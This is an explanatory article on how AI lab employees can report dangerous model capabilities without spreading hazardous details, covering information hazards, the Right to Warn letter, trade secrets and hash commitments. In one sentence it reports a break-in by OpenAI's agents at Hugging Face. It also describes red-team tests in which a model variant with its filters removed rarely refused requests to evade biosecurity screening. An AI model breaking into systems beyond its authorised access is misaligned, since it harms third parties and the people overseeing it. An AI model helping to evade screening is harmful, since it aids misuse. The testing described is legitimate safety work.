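# How AI company employees can report dangerous capabilities without spreading dangerous details

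## Why a warning about a dangerous AI capability can itself do harm

Companies that train advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as by building a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Employees run many of these tests, so an employee may well be the first to know that a model has such a capability. Occasionally an employee will conclude that the company is handling the finding badly and want to tell someone who can act on it.

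Reporting a dangerous AI capability differs from ordinary whistleblowing because the evidence itself can be dangerous. An engineer who reports a faked brake test can hand over the whole file without helping anyone cause a crash. But if an evaluator reports that a model helped with a pathogen, the full file may give its readers the same help. Employers also usually require staff to keep such files confidential, which is a separate problem that people often confuse with this one.

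### How a company finds a dangerous capability

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Some evaluations are automated question sets. In others, testers give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare their results. Researchers call the difference "uplift". Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, whose February 2026 study of biology tasks appears in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, explained uplift as people performing better than they would with only internet resources.

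Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do if somebody got past them. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested one variant of OpenAI's model without the filters that check conversations for biological misuse, another with no biological safeguards at all, and others with the full set that ordinary users would meet. An early variant without the filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while the variants with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. A model may therefore be able to do something that users can't get it to do, and anyone writing a warning needs to make clear which of the two they are describing.

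Developers compare the results with a threshold, a written description of the capability level at which stronger precautions begin. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore affect what the company must do next, and possibly whether it can release the model.

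Developers now report dangerous capabilities in their own models. OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In November OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological capabilities. CB-1 means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, and CB-2 that it could functionally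 replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026).

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, runs an uplift study on an unreleased model. Novices with the model do far better at a restricted biological task than novices who have only public sources. She concludes that the model has crossed the company's danger threshold. Her manager looks at the same results and records the threshold as not crossed, and the company releases the model.

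The manager may be right. Threshold decisions leave a lot of room for judgement, as Anthropic's November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. Expert teams used the model on research scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 bacteriophage participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how novel its own ideas were. The company left the model below the CB-2 threshold. Thezvi agreed with the decision, then asked what higher number would have changed it.

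Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. In August OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. Within weeks it had more evidence and designated Astra Critical. In November the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. OpenAI called the model Critical even though no model managed to attack a fully protected target, as Infobae reported, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

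The evaluator in the hypothetical case has a strong result and a disagreement about what it means, but no proof of a cover-up. She thinks someone outside her reporting line should look at the result and the disagreement.

### What in her file is dangerous

This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People also use the term for the information itself. Because the information has to be true, the better founded the evaluator's warning is, the more dangerous its attachments are likely to be. If she has misread her study and the model's instructions do not work, for example, her transcripts are mostly harmless.

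Bostrom sorted information hazards in several ways, and three of his categories bear directly on her file.

Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" uses the term "data hazard" for specific data that creates risk if it spreads, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An evaluator's transcripts of a model coaching a novice through a dangerous task are also data hazards, as are the prompts that produced them.

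An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. If the model found an unexpected way to do the task, one sentence describing it could be an idea hazard even after the employee has deleted every transcript.

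Drawing attention to information can create a hazard even when the information is already public; this is called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and pointing out an especially potent one shortens the search. An employee's conclusion carries some of this risk even without details, since it identifies both a type of task and a model that is good at it. Once the company has released the model, anyone with an account can try the task. However, a general statement probably adds less risk than it did a few years ago, because developers now publish such statements themselves.

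Keeping quiet about an idea does not reliably contain it either. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that publicly pursues a former employee over a leaked biology result would run the same risk.

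None of this settles whether the evaluator should speak. Bostrom catalogued harms but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. The evaluator can still use his categories to go through a file page by page, since the pages are rarely all equally hazardous.

Organisations that publish warnings already withhold some details. While testing Astra on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI announced that the flaws existed but gave the details only to the software's maintainers. Attackers could have used the evidence for the capability, at least until the maintainers fixed the code. Publishing such evidence is riskier in biology, because nobody can patch a pathogen. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability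 Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that its investigators had obtained viable attack plans from four popular chatbots. It withheld its prompts and one detail of a plan so that the report could not serve as a blueprint, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

### Why a document may be secret

Almost everything in the evaluator's file is confidential information, which just means non-public information about the company. A trade secret is a narrower category of information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Firms have good reason to take those steps. Bostrom counted losing intellectual property to a rival as an information hazard, and he listed non-disclosure agreements and physical security among the defences.

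A document may be kept secret to protect commercial interests, because its contents are dangerous, or because the law restricts it. The main legal restriction is classification, by which a government formally limits information to people it has authorised, but other statutes can restrict technical information that no official has classified. A document can be secret for all three reasons or for only one, like some of those in the evaluator's file.

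If an appendix describes how the company trained the model, rivals would pay for it, but it would be of little direct use to somebody planning an attack. The transcripts could help an attacker but would give a competitor almost nothing. The manager's note recording the threshold as not crossed wouldn't help anybody build anything, and it probably has little economic value. It is still confidential, and it may be the page the company would least like to see in a newspaper. An overseer would probably want to read the note before the other documents.

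As far as the hypothetical goes, no government has classified any of these pages. But governments do keep secrets about AI testing, and those need not involve trade secrets or dangerous recipes. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the beginning of August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* said the framework was still confidential and that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say whether they had taken part. CBS News did not report that anyone had classified the framework, and officials, like companies, can simply decline to publish a document.

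Outsiders find it difficult to tell these reasons apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes in redacted form, includes a section on the scope of the redactions, which is more than readers usually get. Even so, readers can't tell by looking at a redacted paragraph whether it hides a business plan, a hazard or something embarrassing.

The distinction matters because each kind of secrecy protects different people. The company loses money if the training appendix leaks. If the transcripts leak, strangers may die, and no court can retrieve the information. Someone who passes on classified material may have committed a crime, even if the contents are harmless. The 2024 Right to Warn letter from current and former AI company employees proposed protecting trade secrets, but that does not address the danger from the transcripts. And a company that labels everything "dangerous"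 can use the danger of the transcripts as an excuse to keep the manager's note secret.

### How the warning goes wrong

The evaluator could send the whole file to a journalist, or post it. People worry about this failure most, with some reason, because copies multiply and even a careful recipient has colleagues, backups and an email account that somebody might break into. Having the information can also make a person a target, which Bostrom calls the knowing-too-much hazard. The damage depends partly on the released model's safeguards. If they hold, the model will refuse when a reader tries her prompts, but the transcripts will still be dangerous because they contain work the model has already done. The company can also respond by talking about the leak instead of the threshold.

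She could also say nothing, perhaps because she decides that any disclosure is too dangerous or cannot tell which of her promises to the company are binding. Her silence does little harm if the manager was right. But if the manager was wrong, the model stays on the market with safeguards chosen on the basis of a mistaken record, and people outside the company are unlikely to notice. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, assessed the public evidence. A review of that kind would not find an internal study that the company had left out. Outside testers such as SecureBio see more, but only if a company gives them access.

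An employee could instead leave out everything sensitive and say only that her employer is ignoring a serious biological danger. This would reveal no dangerous details, but an official who received the warning couldn't tell it from a rumour or a grudge, and would have no test, model version or decision to ask about. The company could truthfully reply that it evaluated the model and found it below the threshold. Public warnings from AI company staff are often about this general. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030 or so, as CBS News reported. That may be quite an accurate account of what his colleagues believe, but it doesn't identify anything an inspector could check.

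Even a vague warning carries some risk. A report that a particular company's new model is unusually good at forbidden biology gives a regulator too little information to act on, but it may still help a malicious person decide which model to try first.

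## What the 2024 Right to Warn letter says about trade secrets

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked developers to let their staff take concerns about risk outside the company. The signatories accepted that employees should still protect trade secrets when criticizing a company openly. This limit was not designed for dangerous material such as the evaluator's transcripts.

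Seven of the letter's thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them were still at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. TIME reported that the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

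The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their models' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could provide it, but broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories thought whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them involved none. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), the lawyer Stephen Kohn partly disagreed, saying that exceptions in about 45 US states could cover a valid concern about catastrophe even if no law had been broken.

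OpenAI's exit paperwork was the immediate grievance. When Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a clause against criticising it, and he refused, although he understood that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) collects his statement and several others. Nanda wrote that he had nothing particular to warn about and had signed the letter partly to show that it wasn't only about OpenAI. Hilton's reason is closest to the hypothetical evaluator's situation. He worried that the teams applying OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might get too little time to do it properly, and that an employee who saw the company break such a commitment could tell nobody but the company.

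### The four principles

The letter has no legal force. It asks companies to make four commitments, which the signatories called principles.

Under the first principle, a company would drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risk, and would not punish critics by interfering with equity or other benefits they have already earned. This principle has little to do with trade secrets, because people can criticise a company without revealing anything confidential.

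The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Its wording contains no exception for trade secrets.

The letter's third principle is that companies should support a culture of open criticism. Employees could take their concerns to the public, as well as to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

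Under the letter's fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". In return, the signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, employees would remain free to go to the public.

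In his commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders assigned a type of information to each principle. He classed trade secrets as part of confidential information, and used "intellectual property and trade secrets" to mean information about how a company's systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, weakening the company's competitive advantage.

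| Principle | Information it covers, on Saunders's reading | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bans on criticism | Public information, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, excluding trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public, the board, regulators and an independent organisation |
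| 4. Publication as a fallback | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, if other processes have failed or no adequate process exists |

In Saunders's model of a good anonymous process, the report goes simultaneously to every director, a relevant regulator and a technically trained official at a government body without regulatory powers. If the company heard first, it could try to bury the matter. His example of a bad process was a phone line to a single director who can identify the caller and keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

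Saunders also wanted the independent organisation to have a duty to protect what it receives. Ideally it would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. This would suit the evaluator, because only a handful of people would see her transcripts and the public would still learn that something was wrong.

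Saunders illustrated the fallback with an imaginary company and an employee called Eve. In his good example, Eve reports a concern through the anonymous process, and company policy allows 30 days for a reply explaining how the company will address it. After 30 days without a reply, she talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In his bad example, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

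The letter sets no deadline. The 30 days come from Saunders, and they could be a long wait if the model is already on the market. A failed process would also be easier to recognize if the company never replied. The hypothetical evaluator would more likely get a prompt reply that the company had considered her result and stood by its decision, and it's unclear whether the process would then have failed. Saunders wanted companies not to act against employees who tell the public that a process has failed, which suggests that a sincere claim of failure might be enough. But he also wrote that nobody should need this fallback if the other processes are fair and responsive, and a reply she disagrees with may still be fair.

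### Whether a regulator may see a trade secret

Read literally, the open-criticism principle applies its trade-secret condition to concerns raised with anyone on its list, including regulators and directors as well as the public. This is strange because the board is responsible for the company's trade secrets, and a regulator may need to see one to judge the risk.

Saunders mostly avoids the problem by saying that employees can report trade secrets relevant to a concern through the anonymous process, and leave them out when they speak openly. Suppose the evaluator signs her name and writes directly to a regulator. She attaches the appendix on how the company trained the model because it explains why the next model will probably be better at the same dangerous task. On his reading, the anonymous process would cover that appendix, but open criticism would not. It's hard to see why she should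 have to be anonymous for the regulator to read it.

The letter can also be read more generously. It requires employees to protect trade secrets "appropriately", which is weaker than requiring them to leave trade secrets out, and a regulator that keeps the appendix confidential has arguably protected them. Saunders's wording is stricter than the text he signed. He described the letter's proposals as "principles, not laws" and expected anyone implementing them to work out the details, so neither interpretation is authoritative. A company that adopted the sentence as written could welcome open criticism and still discipline someone for giving a regulator a training detail, except where a statute overrides the confidentiality agreement.

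### Secret and dangerous information

A document can be a trade secret, hazardous, both or neither. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade secret** | An unpublished training method that makes a model much better at designing pathogens | The amount of computing power a company used to train a model |
| **Not a trade secret** | Transcripts of a model coaching a novice through a dangerous biological task | A manager's note recording that the model did not cross the danger threshold |

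Anthropic drew a similar distinction in October 2026, when it gave desks and internal access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company said that some of its information would help malicious actors, while details of training or computing power are commercial secrets.

The letter's trade-secret condition restricts the top row of the table, while someone trying to prevent an attack would restrict the left-hand column. Only the training method is in both. The condition would stop an employee from publishing the computing figure, even though it helps no attacker. It would let her publish the manager's note, which is a strength because the note shows how the company made its decision. But it would also let her publish the transcripts, assuming they are not a trade secret.

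Only the letter's fourth principle offers any protection against spreading dangerous details. In it, the signatories promise to avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". This covers the evaluation transcripts because they are confidential, but it gives them no more protection than routine meeting minutes, however dangerous their contents. Whether a release is necessary also depends on what the report needs, so a reporter who doubts the evaluator's account may decide that she needs to include the transcripts.

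The anonymous process would reduce the danger indirectly, since employees would report first to a few recipients instead of posting online. This protection depends on companies building the process and recipients storing the material safely.

Within days of the letter, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information "can be outright dangerous", even with good intentions. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but thought the letter would give safety staff free rein to disclose things on their own judgement. He would have preferred a narrower policy that protected discussion of risk without revealing confidential material.

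Achiam was right about the transcripts, but "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, because they accepted that employees should use an adequate process first. His alternative, a rule against sharing any confidential material, would keep the transcripts inside the company, but it would also keep the manager's note there, so the evaluator could give only a general warning that nobody could check.

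Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later publish what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew she could delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her reply is some evidence that teams will include people who might object. But she was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam was at least partly worried about disclosures outside it.

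Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He wrote that in an extreme case, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. He thought it reasonable, though, to ask companies not to sue or blackball someone for sounding the alarm. His approach would probably lead to fewer disclosures, but an employee who went public would still decide alone which pages are safe to release.

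### Who decides what is a trade secret

The Right to Warn letter does not say who decides whether an employee has "appropriately protected" a trade secret. In practice the company decides first, because it controls her job. It could call the results of the uplift study a trade secret and treat any mention of them as a breach.

US law gives the company some basis for claiming a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code (2021), "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information can qualify as trade secrets, even if their economic value is only potential. An archived prosecutors' manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls this definition "very broad".

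The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, breaks the definition of a trade secret into three elements: the information is actually secret, its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, and the information derives economic value from being secret.

The company would probably satisfy the first two easily. Nobody has published the study, and access controls and confidentiality agreements look like reasonable measures. Economic value is harder to show and may differ from page to page. The instruction refers to other people, such as competitors, who could gain economically by disclosing or using the information. A competitor might well want the company's private test questions, which cost money to write and lose much of their value if other developers can train models on them. A bare statement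 that novices did far better with the model than without it is worth much less to a competitor. The company could answer that a rival could learn from even this statement where the model is strong, and that potential value counts under the statute.

The company might also lose customers if the result came out, but under the wording of the instruction, harm from bad publicity looks different from value that someone else could get by using a secret. The manager's note has the weakest claim to trade secret protection. Courts could disagree with any of this. *§ 6.02 Analysis of the DTSA*, a legal treatise, quotes a description of trade secrets as "one of the most elusive and difficult concepts in the law to define".

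The first reply to the labelling objection is that calling information a trade secret doesn't make it one in court. According to the same treatise, whether information is a trade secret is ordinarily a question of fact. This is true but gives an employee little comfort, because a court may consider the question years after the company has dismissed her, and she has to decide what to send before she knows the answer.

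Another reply is that, on Saunders's reading, the anonymous process and the publication fallback both cover trade secrets, so a company that applied the trade secret label too broadly could block open criticism but not the other two routes. If the company had no anonymous process, the letter would already let employees go public, so overusing the label would gain the company nothing. This reply works only for a company that has accepted all four of the letter's principles.

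Companies could also adopt Saunders's definition, which is narrower than the statute's. He limited trade secrets to information that could help another organisation replicate a system. An uplift result would not qualify, although the training appendix might. This would solve most of the labelling problem for test results. It would not address hazard, because transcripts don't help anyone rebuild a model, so even hazardous ones would not count as trade secrets.

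A dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters who decides what is confidential. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, before the letter appeared. He said the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers, although he had first redacted the confidential parts. He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. Zvi relayed this account and noted that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

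The second dispute came in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied doing so, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

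OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carried the full statement, which does not identify the information, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers mishandled a real secret, shared something harmless or did neither. A company could have issued much the same statement even after promising to respect open criticism "so long as trade secrets … are appropriately protected".

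Anthropic's agreement with METR contains a partial remedy. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Nobody rules on the dispute, but readers learn that it exists. The agreement does not give Anthropic employees the right to challenge redactions in public. Such disputes are likely to continue because, as CNA also reports, information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can be relevant to assessing a model's risks. Even METR's staff do not automatically see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

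### Whether any developer has adopted the process

No leading developer has publicly adopted the process the letter describes, a single anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI has adopted more of it than the others. Its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 lets staff report AI safety concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's Compliance team runs the line and decides, with subject experts, whether to pass a concern to senior leadership or to a board committee. Staff can also go to regulators, Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company first.

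The recipients do not include an independent organisation. Under the policy, someone who reports misconduct should get an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern there is no such deadline, and Compliance only has to say when its review has ended, so Eve would not know when to stop waiting. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct, which is close to the opposite of the letter's fourth principle.

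When OpenAI announced the policy, it treated secrecy and danger as one problem. It wrote that it still distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which remains prohibited, subject to the right to make protected disclosures, because of the technology's implications for US national security. National security is a good reason to keep a transcript or a dangerous training method secret, but a poor reason to protect most commercial secrets, and the prohibition as worded covers trade secrets whether or not they are dangerous.

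In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. The nonprofit found that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations it had made. It also found no way for employees to appeal an outcome, and no clear sign that Compliance is independent of the company's executives.

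Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff can report anonymously to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the concern is about that officer. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by late January 2026.

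OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, Rocket Drew reported in The Information. The worry has some basis, since Saunders himself imagined an employee using a whistleblower form to leak unrelated intellectual property. But it concerns the top row of the table, and a company can address it by limiting who receives a report.

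Under the letter's terms, employees of every leading developer may still take their concerns to the public because no adequate process exists. But the companies have not agreed to those terms, so an evaluator who publishes cannot count on her employer to honor the fourth principle.

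## How much technical detail a report needs

If the evaluator in the hypothetical case decides to report her uplift study to someone outside the company, she has to choose how much of it to include. A first report rarely needs her transcripts. If she identifies the decision she disputes and the records behind it, an authority with the power to demand those records can start investigating, and anyone who intercepts the report will learn very little about biology.

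### Four levels of detail

The table shows what she might send at four levels of detail, with invented dates and numbers.

| Level | What the evaluator might send |
|---|---|
| Concern | "My employer has released a model that I believe gives dangerous help with biology, and I think it handled the evidence badly." |
| Decision | "On 3 March the company recorded that its new model had not crossed the biological threshold in its safety framework. I ran the study behind that decision and told my manager in writing that I thought the model had crossed it. The company released the model on 12 March." |
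| Test | "Forty novices planned one stage of a restricted biological process. Twenty had the model with its safeguards off, and 14 of them produced a plan that expert graders passed. Twenty had only the internet, and 3 of them did." |
| Raw material | The transcripts, prompts, task instructions and grading key |

An official who receives a report that states only the concern can ask the employee for more detail, or wait to see whether anyone else at the company writes in. Outsiders who saw a leaked copy would learn which company's model to try and in which field.

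The decision gives the official much more to work with. He can look up the wording of the threshold, ask for the record of 3 March, and check whether the company mentioned the study in its system card, the document that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. The company can't dismiss his inquiry by replying that it evaluated the model, because the evaluator has already told him that. A leak at this level of detail would embarrass the company but tell an attacker little more than the bare concern would.

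A report about a decision is less useful if nobody can tell what the threshold means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

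The evaluator can partly make up for this by quoting the threshold and giving the framework's version, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. She should also say who made the decision, because the frameworks often leave that unclear. Even then, an official may only be able to establish that the company had the study and released the model anyway.

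The recipient needs the test level to judge whether she is right about the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report about biological evaluations, including the method, the number and type of participants, any extra software or training the testers used to draw out the model's abilities, and how much the model improved on existing methods that don't use AI. A biologist could use these details to spot an unfair comparison group or a task that has little to do with real weapons work, and a government institute could rerun the test. In the invented example, chance would rarely produce a gap between 14 and 3 successes in groups of 20, so she and her manager would probably argue about whether the task was a good proxy for the danger.

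A leaked test summary might reveal which stage of the work the model makes easier, which could be an idea hazard. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the type of task and leaving out the organism and the exact step. This is harder in cybersecurity, because a description of the test can give away most of the method. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a model that it released only to selected partners. Anthropic put a program in an isolated container and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," a method that anybody with access to the model could copy.

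A specialist with the raw material could regrade the answers, repeat the study, and judge whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory, but anyone who stole the material could follow those instructions.

Different recipients can receive different levels of technical detail. Kolt and colleagues call this "differential disclosure", although they proposed it for companies, not individual employees. Under their proposal, governments would receive details of how a company trains its models. Participating competitors and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A report on a safety incident would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

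That arrangement protects trade secrets better than it protects dangerous information. A list of biological training data would go only to governments, while evidence that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen would also go to competitors and independent experts. Kolt and colleagues recognised that malicious actors might intercept reports, and suggested that developers could tell only some government bodies about the most dangerous capabilities. An employee who uses their approach should consider how dangerous each part of her report is, as well as its commercial value, when deciding who receives it.

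### Reports that point to evidence

The evaluator can also tell the recipient where the evidence is without attaching it. She names the test, its date and the record that an authority could demand. For example, she might add this to her account of the decision:

> "The results are in the uplift study report of 26 February, and the decision is in the release approval of 3 March. The company stores the transcripts with the study report. I have not attached them because they contain instructions that might work."

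An authority with legal power can request those documents from the company. The transcripts then go directly from the company to a recipient who has prepared for them, without passing through the evaluator's email. It is also harder for the company to hand over only a convenient selection when the authority requests a named report than when it requests "all relevant material". The evaluator has still disclosed confidential information, but much less of it.

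One proposed US channel would ask for about this much detail. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to let developers and members of the public report "critical safety incidents" confidentially. A report would give the date, why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Only staff with a specific need to know could read it.

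But the draft defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a failure of risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control of the model. Her case, a disputed threshold decision, isn't clearly any of these. The Center's director would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public.

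Pointing to evidence doesn't work if the recipient has no power to demand it or the company no longer has it. It can also expose the employee if only a few people have opened the study report. She could instead name a document many colleagues have seen, such as the release approval, and let the authority follow its references to the study.

### Hash commitments

The company might change the study report after she has named it, or accuse her of inventing its contents. A hash commitment gives her some protection against both. She uses this formula:

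C = H(m || r)

Here m is the document, r is a long random number, and || means joining the two end to end. H is a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code, and C is the code she gets. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file, or find two files that give the same code.

To make the commitment, she generates r, joins it to the document and computes C. She then posts C publicly or gives it to someone who can later vouch for the date, such as a lawyer or a regulator. She keeps r secret. Later, someone supplies the document and r, and the checker repeats the calculation. Because changing even a comma would produce a completely different result, a match with C shows that the document is exactly the one she committed to and that it existed by the date she shared C.

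The random number prevents people from guessing what the note says. The manager's note may be a standard form with "crossed" or "not crossed" in one box. If she hashed the note alone, anyone who saw the code could hash every likely version and look for a match, and an ordinary computer could try 10,000 versions in well under a second. If r is 256 random bits, they would have to try up to 2^256 values of r for each version, which is infeasible. She should also fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise she could later claim that the last few characters of the document were part of the random number.

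A match shows only that the evaluator didn't make up or alter the document after she handed over the code. It doesn't show that the document is true or who wrote it. She could have handed over the code for a fake study report, or codes for several contradictory versions, and later revealed whichever version suited her.

A hash commitment also doesn't settle whether she may keep the document. Checking the code requires the exact file, but taking a copy home may breach her contract or, for some material, the law. It also creates another copy that could be stolen. She could instead compute the code, C, at work and take away only C and the random number, r. An authority that later obtained the company's copy could check it against C. The check would fail even if the company had only re-saved the file in another format, so a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove tampering.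 Her contract and the law also determine whether she may take C and r.

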